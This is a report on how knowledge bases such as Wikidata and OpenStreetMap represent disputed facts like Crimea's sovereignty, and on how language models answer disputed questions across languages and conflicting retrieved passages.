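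| Disputed by | Russia | Ukraine, UN General Assembly |
| Reference | UN resolution of March 2014 | Russian constitution |
| Rank | normal | normal |

What a program gets from this entry depends on how it reads it. The results also change if editors give the first statement preferred rank:

| What the program takes | Both statements normal | Ukraine preferred |
|---|---|---|
| The full entry | both countries, with qualifiers, references and ranks | the same, with Ukraine marked as preferred |
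| Best-ranked values | Ukraine and Russia | Ukraine |
| Every statement as a bare triple | (Crimea; country; Ukraine), (Crimea; country; Russia) | the same two triples |

Only the full entry shows the dispute. If both statements have normal rank, a query for the best-ranked values returns both countries, just as a query about Lake Ontario would return Canada and the United States. A reader could conclude that a border runs through Crimea. If the statement for Ukraine is preferred, the query leaves out the Russian claim. Bare triples pasted into a prompt also lose the ranks, and a search that supplies only the closest triple might give the model either country as a plain fact. The choice of text matters because a model's answer about Crimea can change with what it receives, as *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) found.

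*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of language models from how many obscure facts they know, and it took some of its answers from Wikidata. Wikidata placed Cape Plaka, in Crimea, in Ukraine. It placed Loaita Cay, a tiny island in the South China Sea, in Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. A model could therefore lose a point for naming another claimant. The paper either drops such a question, as with Loaita Cay, or accepts Wikidata's answer with a caveat.

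Lower-ranked statements could also be the first dropped in an emergency. *Determine if there are consistently used top ranked Wikidata statements*, a task on Wikimedia's software planning site, Phabricator, proposes keeping the top-ranked statements if Wikidata suffers a catastrophic loss of data.

Some databases allow only one answer. The University of Sydney's *Crimea* record has one country field, which contains "Russian Federation". The record's "high confidence" rating is for the location, not the country. Natural Earth, a free set of map data, has shown Crimea as part of Russia since 2017 without marking it as disputed. According to *The problem of county borders in Natural Earth dataset* (2024), almost all open-source software that draws world maps uses this data by default. A developer can therefore find Crimea listed under Ukraine in one source and under Russia in another, with no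 sign of a dispute in either.

### What goes wrong without the qualifiers

Conspiracy theorists have claimed that Barack Obama was born in Kenya instead of Hawaii. Kroll, Plötzky and colleagues (2022), in *What a Publication Tells You*, describe a Wikidata statement that gave a false birthplace for him, with a qualifier to show that the claim came from a conspiracy theory. In its full form, such a statement is accurate and could help someone who studies the theory. Without the qualifier, it could become:

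(Barack Obama; place of birth; Kenya)

A deprecated rank would keep this triple out of ordinary queries. But a developer who exports every statement and strips the ranks would put it in the model's prompt beside the correct birthplace. Nothing in the prompt would mark it as false, so the model could only use what it learned in training to tell the two apart.

Turning the qualifiers into separate triples doesn't solve the problem. Kroll and colleagues use a medical study that found different risks of a rare blood clot after two Covid vaccines, 4.01 for one and 3.58 for the other. Suppose that software extracts four triples, two linking the vaccines to the clot and two linking the clot to the risks. A query for each vaccine's risk then returns all four combinations, and two of them are wrong. The same thing would happen to Crimea if its entry became:

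(Crimea; country; Ukraine)

(Crimea; country; Russia)

(Crimea; disputed by; Ukraine)

(Crimea; disputed by; Russia)

All four triples come from the entry, but they no longer show which country disputes which statement.

GPTKB, a knowledge base that researchers generated with a language model, avoids some of this confusion by including the dispute in the names it uses. Its *Crimea* entry refers to a "Republic of Crimea (claimed by Russia)" and an "Autonomous Republic of Crimea (recognized by Ukraine)". GPTKB also has a separate entry called *Crimea (by Russian authorities after 2014)*. The qualifiers stay attached when someone copies a triple into a prompt, but software can't easily use them to find every disputed territory.

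Separate entries make most sense when the dispute is about a category boundary. A contributor to *Persistent and stable identifiers*, a discussion among volunteer mapmakers, uses Serbia as an example. If people disagree about what area Serbia covers, Wikidata can keep both claims in one entry and use qualifiers to show who supports or rejects each. If they disagree about what Serbia fundamentally is, the contributor would ideally create separate entries. But someone who types "Serbia" would still reach one entry first, so the software's default would favour one definition.

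### How often do editors record doubt?

In March 2026, Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, published a taxonomy based on the whole of Wikidata at the start of 2025. About 20 percent of the 1.62 billion statements had a qualifier. The researchers multiplied how often each qualifier occurred by a measure of how many different properties it was used with, and sorted the top 300 into four classes:

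| Class | What the qualifier does | Example, with the qualifier in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Context | limits when, where or to what a statement applies | Peoria has 190,985 inhabitants [on 1 April 2020] |
| Epistemic or uncertainty | shows how certain or precise a statement is | Constantine of Preslav created the Cyrillic script [hypothesis] |
| Structural | supplies a necessary part of the value | a substance's boiling point [at a stated pressure] |
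| Additional | adds detail without changing the meaning | Jimmy Carter was US president [39th] |

Dropping the qualifier "hypothesis" makes the statement about the Cyrillic script too strong, whereas the statement about Carter is still true without "39th". Falquet and Aljalbout found that qualifiers that limit a statement's context account for less than 10 percent of all qualifier uses, though an earlier paper had suggested that many or even most qualifiers do this.

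The taxonomy could help developers decide which qualifiers to keep, but it would be risky for disputed facts because it puts "statement supported by" among the additional qualifiers, which supposedly don't change the meaning. In the Crimea entry, who supports each statement is one of the main things a reader needs to know. A program that kept only the context and uncertainty qualifiers would lose that information.

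Entries rarely record doubt, even on art, where scholars often disagree. Di Pasquale and colleagues examined almost 3 million works and counted every statement with a qualifier expressing doubt, an unknown value or a rank that kept it out of the plain triples. These made up 0.3 percent of statements about films and recordings, 0.4 percent about texts and 1.8 percent about visual art. In visual art, nearly all were unknown values or approximate ones marked "circa". Qualifiers for other kinds of doubt, such as "possibly" and "disputed", appeared on about one statement in 3,200.

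The researchers compared Wikidata with the image database of the RKD, a Dutch institute for art history that deliberately keeps rejected attributions. About 8.6 percent of the RKD's attributions were discarded ones, compared with 0.13 percent of those for Wikidata's paintings from the 17th to 20th centuries that had no link to the RKD. The RKD specialises in Dutch and Flemish art, whose attributions may have changed unusually often, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of more than sixtyfold.

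Even recorded doubts are hard to find, because editors have used 419 different values for one of the main qualifiers and 200 for another, including near-duplicates such as "allegation" and "allegedly". Di Pasquale and colleagues propose a separate certainty scale with five or seven steps. That would suit a doubtful attribution, but it would fit the dispute over Crimea poorly, because both governments are certain of their claims.

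### Ranks without reasons, and sources that disagree

Deprecated statements are not a good guide to disputes either. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) found 10 million of them as of January 2021, less than 1 percent of all statements. Five properties accounted for about 90 percent of them, mostly in statements about stars and other objects in space, where, for example, a new measurement of a star's distance replaces an older one. By then editors had permanently removed 76.5 million statements, although many of these removals only merged duplicates or reformatted dates.

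Some editors delete disputed statements because they overlook the option to deprecate them. A user on Wikimedia Phabricator complained that most newcomers don't notice ranks and that people remove statements they should deprecate. After a deletion, the losing side of the dispute remains only in the entry's edit history.

Editors also seldom explain their rankings. Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (*WiDiff*, 2026) found a stated reason for 35 percent of deprecations in Wikidata's edit history, but for only 4 percent of preferred ranks. If Ukraine's claim to Crimea had preferred rank, a reader would be unlikely to find the reason in the entry. Editors reversed few of these rankings, perhaps because they agreed with them or never noticed them. Koutsiana and colleagues found that the kind of discussion editors face when they do object often ends without consensus.

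References are in better condition. Amaral and colleagues found that 77 percent of statements had at least one. They used crowdworkers and automatic checks to assess references in English, Dutch, Swedish, Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese. In each language, about 90 percent were relevant, meaning the source supported the statement. The types of source varied much more between languages. In the English sample, 78 percent of references were to biology databases and scientific publications, while 81 percent of the Dutch ones were to museums and other institutions for art, history or heritage. Wikipedia was the source for 41 percent of the Japanese references and 33 percent of the Spanish ones, so the outcome of an edit war there could reappear in Wikidata with a reference attached.

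A relevant reference can't settle a dispute over territory. The UN resolution supports the statement that Crimea is in Ukraine, and the Russian constitution supports the statement that it is in Russia, so both would pass a relevance test. The references do show who made each claim, which is a good reason to keep them when exporting the entry.

### Two norms in one entry

The same method could work for norms. An entry could record who holds a norm, what share of people they are, where they live, since when they have held it and who rejects it. With invented details, a fuller version of CultureBank's divided entry on tipping in Australia might be:

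| | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | diners need not tip | diners should tip for good service |
| Held by | 60 percent of adults | 30 percent of adults |
| Where | all states | mainly large cities |
| Since | before 1990 | about 2005 |
| Rejected by | some restaurant staff | a consumer group |
| Source | national survey, 2026 | the same survey |

Both statements should have normal rank here. If editors gave the majority's norm preferred rank, a query would return only "diners need not tip" and leave out the 30 percent, as happens when a survey's most common answer becomes the national norm.

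None of the cultural collections described earlier combines all these fields. CultureBank comes closest, but it leaves out the dissenting view. The conditions stored in CultureAtlas and NormBank show when a norm applies, not how many people accept it.

Museums have a more developed model in CIDOC CRM, a data standard from the International Council of Museums that can treat each attribution of a painting as a separate event with its own date and author. Di Pasquale and colleagues show how it would record *Girl Reading a Letter at an Open Window*, which was attributed to Rembrandt in the 18th century, to de Hooch in 1821, and to Vermeer in 1860 by the critic Thoré, whose attribution scholars now accept. A norm entry could likewise store each report with its date and the person who made it. Readers could then tell whether two reports conflict or the custom has changed.

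The extra fields would help a model only if they reached the prompt. Europeana, a large online collection of European heritage, can store conflicting information from different museums, but its web pages don't show it. A developer could put the tipping entry in the prompt as a sentence: "In a 2026 survey, 60 percent of Australian adults thought diners need not tip, and 30 percent thought they should." This takes more words than a triple, but it needs no special software.

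How the sentence names its source also matters, because the Qwen model that Arif and colleagues tested accepted false norms attributed to a guide but was less likely to accept those presented as hearsay.

### Can an entry avoid taking sides?

An entry that ranks two claims equally can still favour one side through its choice of relations. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted facts from state media and found "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia" in Russian coverage and "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula" in Ukrainian. A graph with a relation for "rejoined" but not for "annexed" would favour Russia. Counting sources would not correct this. Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99 percent of the English-language facts on most Crimean topics, largely because the Russian collection was about 50 times the size of the Ukrainian one.

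Labels that look neutral can also contain a judgement. Wikimedia Commons' *Crimea* page describes the peninsula as disputed between "Ukraine (de jure) and Russia (de facto)", meaning that it is Ukraine's by law but under Russia's control. Russia's government says the law is on its side too. A less contentious entry would separate control from ownership:

(Russia; has controlled; Crimea), since 2014

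(Russia; claims; Crimea)

(Ukraine; claims; Crimea)

Both governments could accept these triples, because they describe who controls or claims the territory, not who is entitled to it. But the triples don't directly answer the question of which country Crimea is in.

A different objection is that recording every claim creates false balance. Ranking Hawaii and Kenya equally as Obama's birthplace would make a baseless theory look reasonable. Croatian Wikipedia similarly gave deniers' death tolls for Jasenovac the same weight as historians' figures. Support can also be lopsided in a dispute between governments. In March 2014, the UN General Assembly backed Ukraine's territorial integrity by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. An entry that lists Ukraine and Russia as equal claimants omits that vote unless a qualifier records it.

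In 2018, volunteers at OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit, argued about how much of a border dispute the map should record. Hormann (2018), in *DWG policy on Crimea*, thought the map should contain a single consistent model of observable reality and leave out the "spectrum of opinions" about borders. Ramm (2018), in *DWG policy on Crimea*, replied that some claims are more than opinions. For instance, India and China have laws on how maps must show their borders, and anyone can check what those laws require. He also noted that Portugal still officially claims Olivenza, a town in Spain, so a rule based on official claims would mark some quiet places as disputed.

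Another contributor to *DWG policy on Crimea* wanted to record all serious claims, along with who controls the land, and to exclude the "trolls" who claim territory that nobody will ever recognise as theirs. This would prevent the worst false balance, but somebody would have to decide which claims are serious.

OpenStreetMap had already put Crimea inside the boundaries of both Russia and Ukraine and marked it as disputed. In its ruling, published by the OpenStreetMap Foundation, the project's Data Working Group admitted that this was not a good long-term solution and that some software might have trouble with a region in two countries. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *WikiProject Crimea*, the group later decided to assign Crimea to whichever country controlled it on the ground, but the foundation reversed that decision without explanation. In June 2026, a user complained on OpenStreetMap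 that the map labelled Crimea as Russian and so supported a land grab. Another user answered that the map showed Crimea as part of both countries to prevent a constant edit war.

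## What does a model answer when its sources disagree?

An entry can hold both claims to Crimea, but someone who asks a chatbot which country Crimea is in gets an answer from a model. The prompt may contain both claims, one of them or neither, and the model also read about Crimea during training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict that can result:

| Conflict | What disagrees | Example |
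|---|---|---|
| Inter-context | passages in the same prompt | one passage quotes the Russian constitution and another the UN resolution |
| Context-memory | a supplied passage and what the model learned in training | a passage puts Crimea in Ukraine, but the model says "Russia" when it has no passage |
| Intra-memory | different things the model learned in training | the model says "Ukraine" when asked in Ukrainian and "Russia" when asked in Russian |

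One answer can involve all three. A developer can easily change the passages but not the memory, so a knowledge base is useful in a dispute only if the passages influence the answer.

### The same question in several languages

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, looked for conflicts within a model's memory. They took 251 disputed territories from a list on English Wikipedia and wrote a multiple-choice question about each, such as whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco. They asked each question in English and in the claimants' languages. The test, BorderLines, had 726 questions in 49 languages, and the later version has 720. They used software to translate the sentence pattern and the names separately, so that it couldn't favour one country while translating a whole question.

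Spain controls Ceuta, a city on the African coast that Morocco claims. In the researchers' example, a model asked which country Ceuta belongs to answers "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic. The researchers score such answers in three ways.

Factuality is whether the English answer names the country that Wikipedia lists as in control. The model said "Spain", so Ceuta scores 100.

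Consistency is the percentage of answer pairs that match. For Ceuta, the Spanish and English answers match but the Arabic one differs from both, so one of the three pairs matches and the score is 33.3.

Geopolitical bias is whether the model names the controlling country more often when asked in that country's own language:

bias = (C − N) / N

C is the score for questions in the controlling country's language, and N is the score for questions in the other claimants' languages. For Ceuta, C is 100 and N is 0, so the formula would divide by zero. The researchers avoid this by averaging C and N over all the territories first. For OpenAI's GPT-4o without any passages, C was 77.4 and N was 67.7:

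bias = (77.4 − 67.7) / 67.7 = 14.3 percent

Only 161 of the 251 territories have a single controlling country. The other 90 count towards consistency but not towards the other two scores.

Answering from memory, GPT-4, the strongest model in the first study, scored 70.8 for consistency, compared with 43.5 for random choices. It therefore tended towards particular answers, but the language of the question could change them. Prompts that asked a model to answer as a nationalist or a UN peacekeeper also changed its answers.

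### Adding passages from Wikipedia

The follow-up test, BordIRlines, adds passages to these questions. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, last revised in 2025, takes 7,436 passages from 905 Wikipedia articles and puts the ten closest to each question in the prompt. The passages are all in the question's language in one version and can be in English or any claimant's language in another. The prompt also includes an instruction to choose one claimant and not to answer "All" or "None".

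Passages in the question's language raised the consistency of Command-R, a model its developer had trained for retrieval, from 64.2 to 74.3, and passages in several languages raised it to 78.7. But passages in the question's language alone lowered GPT-4o's consistency from 79.9 to 77.2 and GPT-4o mini's from 78.6 to 71.7. A likely reason is that a question in Arabic retrieves the Arabic account of a dispute and a question in Spanish retrieves the Spanish one. The scores are mainly of historical interest, since newer models have replaced these 2024 ones.

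Mixing languages also reduced geopolitical bias, from 28.7 to 5.9 percent for Command-R and from 23.6 to 0.9 percent for GPT-4o mini. The researchers then swapped the passages, for example by giving the model Arabic passages with a Spanish question. Llama 3 8B's bias became negative (−9.0 percent), so the passages could affect the answer more than the question's language did.

Factuality also improved, with GPT-4o's score rising from 77 to about 81 percent, but the test was favourable because Wikipedia supplied both the passages and the correct answers. For English questions, about 94 percent of the retrieved passages were in English, so the mix of languages was less varied than it sounds.

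In October 2026, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* ran a less favourable test on the same older models, replacing Wikipedia with articles from state media. Factuality fell in 8 of 16 comparisons and rose in two. Bias was largest when a question in one country's language came with articles from that country's English-language state media, which governments write for foreigners. Llama and Command-R then named the controlling country more than twice as often in its own language as in the others', a bias of over 100 percent.

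Every model answered more consistently across languages when given pooled articles from all the claimants' media than when given one country's media. However, factuality, judged against the reference answer, was lowest with the pooled articles.

### How a neutral passage supports two claimants

Six governments claim the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. One English passage in BordIRlines lists all six in alphabetical order, without favouring any of them, and gives the province or other unit to which each assigns the islands. China, for instance, assigns them to Sansha in Hainan, and Vietnam assigns them to Khánh Hòa Province.

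In one experiment, the researchers supplied only English passages and asked the model to choose a claimant, cite passages and explain its choice. The passages retrieved for each of the six languages included the neutral one. When the question was in Vietnamese, the model chose Vietnam and wrote that the documents showed Vietnam's claims to be "well-established". When it was in simplified Chinese, the model chose China and pointed to the administration of the islands from Sansha. It chose the Philippines when asked in Tagalog, and China when asked in English, Malay or traditional Chinese.

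The other passages differed somewhat between languages, so they may account for part of the variation. A model's explanation is also weak evidence of why it chose an answer. But the example shows that balanced material doesn't guarantee a balanced answer, particularly when the instructions require the model to choose one side.

### Is consistency the right goal?

When GPT-4o had only English passages and didn't have to explain its answer, it answered "Vietnam" in all six languages, for a consistency score of 100 on the Spratly Islands. When it had to explain, its answers matched in 6 of 15 language pairs, for a score of 40. But the model did not handle the dispute well by answering "Vietnam" in every language, because that answer sides with Vietnam against five other governments.

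Crimea is an even clearer example. GPT-4o mini answered "Russia" in English, Russian and Ukrainian when it was given no passages, and "Ukraine" in all three when it was given them, so its answers were perfectly consistent across languages both times.

Li and colleagues give a good reason to want consistent answers anyway. People can accept that wedding customs differ between countries, so a chatbot may reasonably adapt its wedding advice to the user. But competing territorial claims exclude one another, and a chatbot that tells each side what it expects to hear could deepen the division. The researchers also point out that someone who speaks both languages would probably give the same answer in each.

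This argument supports giving everyone the same information, but that information doesn't have to be the name of one country. A model that explained the rival claims to the Spratly Islands in all six languages would be consistent without taking a side. BordIRlines can't score that answer as correct because its prompt doesn't allow it. A better test would allow such answers and check whether the model describes the dispute the same way in each language, including which claim it puts first and which evidence it mentions.

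Even that standard would be too strict for customs. Advice on tipping should differ between Tokyo and New York, but the advice for a meal in either city should be the same whatever language the question is asked in.

### Disputed facts from Wikipedia's reverted edits

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *DYNAMICQA* that a supplied passage changes a model's answer less easily when the model has learned several versions of a fact. The evidence is weaker for disputed facts than for facts that change over time.

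The researchers collected disputed facts from the edit histories of controversial Wikipedia articles. If one editor changes "Greek" to "Turkish" in a sentence about a dish and another reverts the change, the two words become rival answers and the two versions of the sentence become rival passages. The researchers discarded pairs of words that meant nearly the same thing, and excluded edits by anonymous users to avoid vandalism. A language model wrote the questions, and people checked them. Agreement among the checkers was modest, at 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

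This left 694 disputed questions. For comparison, the researchers used 2,500 questions about facts with no recorded edits in Wikidata and 2,495 about facts with at least two, which they treated as changing over time. They asked three models with 7 billion parameters each question, first without a passage and then with one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the passage persuaded the model, meaning that it switched to the passage's answer:

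| Kind of fact | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 78.4 | 70.5 | 61.5 |
| Changing over time | 61.0 | 51.6 | 44.8 |
| Disputed | 63.8 | 62.5 | 59.5 |

All three models were harder to persuade about disputed facts than about stable ones, but the gap ranged from 15 points for Llama 2 to 2 for Qwen2. Differences between the passages may explain part of this gap. The passages about disputed facts were real edits, while the researchers made the false passages about other facts by replacing one name with a similar one. A small model may find a short, clear substitution easier to pick out and repeat.

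The researchers tested whether a model's uncertainty predicts which facts are resistant. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much their meanings varied. For Llama 2 and facts that change over time, this variation had almost no correlation with the effect of the passage (r = 0.003). Passages tended to have less effect on facts with more past edits (r = −0.27), so an entry's edit history may help developers identify resistant facts.

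These small models are also outdated now, and the result may not hold for large ones. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) identified only two notable earlier studies of conflicts within a model's memory, one of them DynamicQA. Until someone repeats the experiment on current models, developers shouldn't assume that disputed facts are especially hard to correct.

### Newer models still change their answers with the language

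In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine. The statements covered ten topics, two of which concerned Crimea. Half expressed Russian positions and half Ukrainian ones. He asked in 112 languages, ten times each, and gave the models no passages to consult. His score is average agreement with the Russian positions minus average agreement with the Ukrainian ones, so −100 is the most pro-Ukrainian result possible.

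The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The score was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. A score may be near zero partly because the models poorly understand a language with little written text, such as Sango. That can't explain the 25.5-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian, which both have plenty of text.

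The answers therefore kept the same direction but varied in strength. If the models had been forced to choose a country, they might have looked perfectly consistent. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training text may have caused the differences, but he didn't trace any answer to its source.

Other recent tests have had similar results. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models and found that 15 took inconsistent stances in Chinese and English. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini got perfect scores in both languages, so inconsistency isn't inevitable. But a perfect score also requires agreeing with the answers the test treats as right, and a model could be consistent without agreeing with them.

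A model's origin can matter more than the language of the question. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), a Korean model favoured Korea's position on four East Asian disputes even when the question wasn't in Korean. *Same question, different history* (2026) looked beyond territory and found that the language of a question affected answers in 21 international disputes over who invented or discovered something. Those disputes are closer than territorial ones to an argument over which country created a dish.

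### Supplied text still has great influence

Older studies disagreed about whether models follow a passage or their memory when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in the passages used. Models kept their own answer 47 percent of the time in a study that only swapped a name in a passage, but followed the passage 96 percent of the time in a study that used fluently written false passages. The paper also cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2 to 33.7 percent when the prompt contained plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

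A model is sometimes right to follow the text it is given. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the same passage could help or harm depending on whether the task required the model to use the passage or its memory. To answer a question about a local custom, the model usually needs the passage, because it may never have learned the custom.

In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) studied questions with no agreed answer. They gave nine leading models of the time arguments from the Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website on 107 issues debated in the United States, from gun control to whether golf is a sport. Some prompts had arguments for one side only, some had three for one side and one for the other, and some were balanced.

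When given no arguments, the models took the same side at least 95 percent of the time in 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue. Arguments from an authoritative source still changed their position on many issues. Someone who controls search results or the entries in a knowledge base could therefore control much of a model's answers.

### When the passages contradict one another

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on conflicting passages in the same prompt. Its 5,781 examples include questions with one right answer and questions where the model should summarise every side. When some passages contained plausible misinformation, GPT-5 answered 61.5 percent of questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 54.6 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.6 percent and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B 27.5 percent.

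The stronger models had a smaller advantage in summarising different perspectives. The researchers estimated how much each passage contributed to a summary and converted this into a score from 0 (all passages contributed equally) to 100 (one passage contributed everything). GPT-5 scored 29.8 and Llama 36.9.

Models tended to favour whichever passage came first. On questions about different things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69 percent of the contributions to Llama's summaries, although each prompt contained about three passages. The first position kept its advantage when the passages were shuffled. But Triedman and Shmatikov mention an earlier study in which larger models favoured later passages. A developer who supplies two claims to Crimea should test both orders, since the order alone could bias the answer.

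*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that conflicts introduced through a knowledge graph lowered accuracy more than those introduced through text. In one setting, the share of exactly correct answers fell by nearly 60 percent or more for every model. This is another reason not to give a model two bare triples about Crimea.

### Pick a side, report the dispute, abstain or ask

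A model can respond to a disputed question in at least four ways. For Crimea, the answers might be:

| Behaviour | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Pick a side | "Crimea is in Ukraine." |
| Report the dispute | "Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014. Ukraine claims it, and the UN General Assembly has backed Ukraine's territorial integrity." |
| Abstain | "I can't take a position on that." |
| Ask | "Do you need to know who controls Crimea, or whose territory most governments consider it to be?" |

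Picking a side is appropriate when only one side has evidence, as with Barack Obama's birthplace. It is also the easiest behaviour to produce, because a multiple-choice prompt can require it. Asking a model to weigh the arguments first can make its choice more consistent. In *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025), this kind of prompt raised GPT-4o's consistency on BorderLines by at least 15 percent over ordinary retrieval, although the models still had to choose one country. Training Llama 3 8B to reason this way produced the most consistent version of that model.

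Reporting the dispute is harder to obtain by instruction. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, asked models to write three-paragraph reports from documents that disagreed, for example about whether infinite scrolling is good web design. They broke each report into separate claims and counted those that some documents supported and others contradicted. A low score is meant to show that the report acknowledged the disagreement. The table gives the percentage of contradicted claims:

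| Instruction | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report | 51.3 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Be cautious and consider all perspectives | 50.4 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| Follow detailed rules on hedging and naming sources | 50.2 | 51.2 | 55.8 |

The instructions barely changed the scores, but the measure may miss some of their effect. If a report properly describes a dispute by stating that one source recommends infinite scrolling and another advises against it, the software may split the sentence into two one-sided claims and count both as failures. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the results suggestive. People would have to read the reports to find out whether the longer instructions helped.

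Telling a model exactly where its answer conflicts with the retrieved documents may work better than general advice. The same researchers had four models answer questions about common misconceptions, then pointed out any such conflicts and asked the models to try again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 89.0 percent, compared with 86.8 percent when the prompt only asked it to attend to the evidence. The other three models gained between 1 and 2.4 points over ordinary retrieval.

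The feedback sometimes made answers worse. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several official-looking documents contradicted it. These questions also have right answers, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback would improve an account of a real dispute.

A developer with access to a model's weights can also change its internal activity directly as it answers. Yang and colleagues recorded Llama's activity as it read each passage alone and then all of them together. While it answered, they pushed its activity towards the average of the separate readings. Without any training, the unevenness of its summaries of different perspectives fell from 36.9 to 27.7, slightly below GPT-5's score. Developers can't use this method on models they can reach only through a company's service.

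Some models abstain or stay neutral without special instructions. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), since updated with newer models, includes statements about China's claims in the South China Sea. Seed 2.0 Lite answered neutrally 78.9 percent of the time and MiniMax M2.7 25.8 percent, while none of the other nine exceeded 9 percent. Ten of the 11 never refused. The models received the same questions, so the differences presumably come from how their developers trained them.

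In *MillStone*, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83.3 percent of the time and on sanctuary cities 68.9 percent of the time. It refused far less often when the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones. A developer who relies on a model's reluctance to take sides could lose that protection by connecting the model to a knowledge base. *MillStone* required a choice between two positions, so it doesn't show whether the model would have described both if allowed.

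The tests of contested questions described here didn't measure whether a model asks for clarification. Asking makes sense when the user's purpose determines the answer. A traveller needs to know who checks passports in Crimea, while a student writing about international law needs to know which claims other governments recognise. But asking users which side they support and answering accordingly would be a mistake, because users would get conflicting answers, just as they do when the answer depends on the language of the question. A clarifying question also delays someone who only wanted a short account of the dispute.

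A knowledge base could help a model choose among these behaviours if its entries record who disputes a statement. Software could check for that record and prompt the model to describe both claims, without comparing documents to detect the conflict. Researchers could test this by giving a current model the same disputed entries with and without the record, asking for open-ended answers in several languages, and having readers from each side judge whether the model described their position fairly.

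## Who should have the last word on a disputed entry?

Before a model can describe both sides of a dispute, someone has to decide that there are two sides and what to call them. Experts, volunteers, the people described, governments and the companies that run the models can all claim that role. Some researchers would give this role to nobody and instead have the model present several views or let the user choose.

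Two cases help to compare these answers. Armenians and Azerbaijanis both regard lavash, a thin flatbread, as part of their own heritage, and the SCALE collection lists it under Armenian cuisine. In the second case, which is invented, 80 percent of adults in a mountain community say a widow should stay away from weddings for a year. The remaining 20 percent, including most of the widows, reject the custom.

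Both cases raise three kinds of question. One is factual, such as how many people support the custom. Another is about categories, such as whether "Armenian cuisine" includes a bread that the neighbours also bake. The third is about use, such as what a chatbot should tell a widow whose sister is getting married. Someone well placed to answer one of these questions may have no special claim to answer the others.

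### Experts and volunteers

The Library of Congress leaves the decision to its policy specialists, who are appointed experts. Experts know the evidence and can apply the same rules to thousands of entries. A food historian can tell a medieval reference to lavash from a modern legend, and an anthropologist can check whether the survey of the mountain community included any of the widows.

But knowing the evidence doesn't give anyone the authority to decide what belongs to whom. Tomatoes came to Italy from the Americas, yet people still consider tomato sauce Italian. Similarly, the date of the oldest known lavash wouldn't show whose cuisine includes it today. Defenders of experts can reply that somebody has to choose a heading, and that a specialist who publishes reasons is easier to challenge than an anonymous editor. This reply would be stronger if the Library's process included an appeal.

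Wikipedia relies instead on volunteers, who cover millions of subjects that no panel would reach, but the result depends on who volunteers. Wikipedia also requires published sources, so a widow who knows the custom firsthand can't cite herself. If the only book on her community is by a visitor who interviewed the elders, the article will probably repeat what the elders told him.

The capture of Croatian Wikipedia shows how badly volunteer control can fail. Supporters of volunteer control can answer that volunteers also ended the capture, and that anyone could compare the Croatian articles with other editions in the meantime. But fixing the problem took about a decade, and a small community may have no other edition to compare its entries with.

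### The people described

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network that promotes Indigenous peoples' control of data about themselves, published the CARE principles. They responded to a movement for open data, which aims to make data easy to find and reuse. Openness mostly helps whoever has the money and computers to use the data, and Indigenous peoples have a long history of outsiders recording their knowledge without permission. The four principles could apply to a cultural knowledge base as follows:

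| Principle | What it asks for | What it could mean here |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | the people described should gain from the data | the community can use the entries in its own schools |
| Authority to control | the people described should govern how others collect and use the data | the community approves entries and can withdraw them |
| Responsibility | those who use the data should show how they support the people's self-determination | the developer reports which products use the entries |
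| Ethics | the people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage | the developer considers later uses, such as training a new model |

Traditional Knowledge labels are a practical tool for the same purpose. Local Contexts, an organisation that supports Indigenous communities, provides labels that each community can adapt in its own words and language. A label might state whom to credit, or that people should hear a song only in a certain season. Others mark material as sacred or restricted to women. The Library of Congress shows such labels with 1890 recordings of Passamaquoddy songs and stories. The labels explain a community's rules but are not legal licences, so they work only if the people who hold the material respect them.

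A knowledge base could enforce a label by storing it as a field in the entry. Before each search, the software would exclude entries whose labels forbid the intended use, so their text could not reach the prompt. This protects only the text in the knowledge base. If a visitor described the same ceremony on a website, the model may have learned that description in training and could still repeat it.

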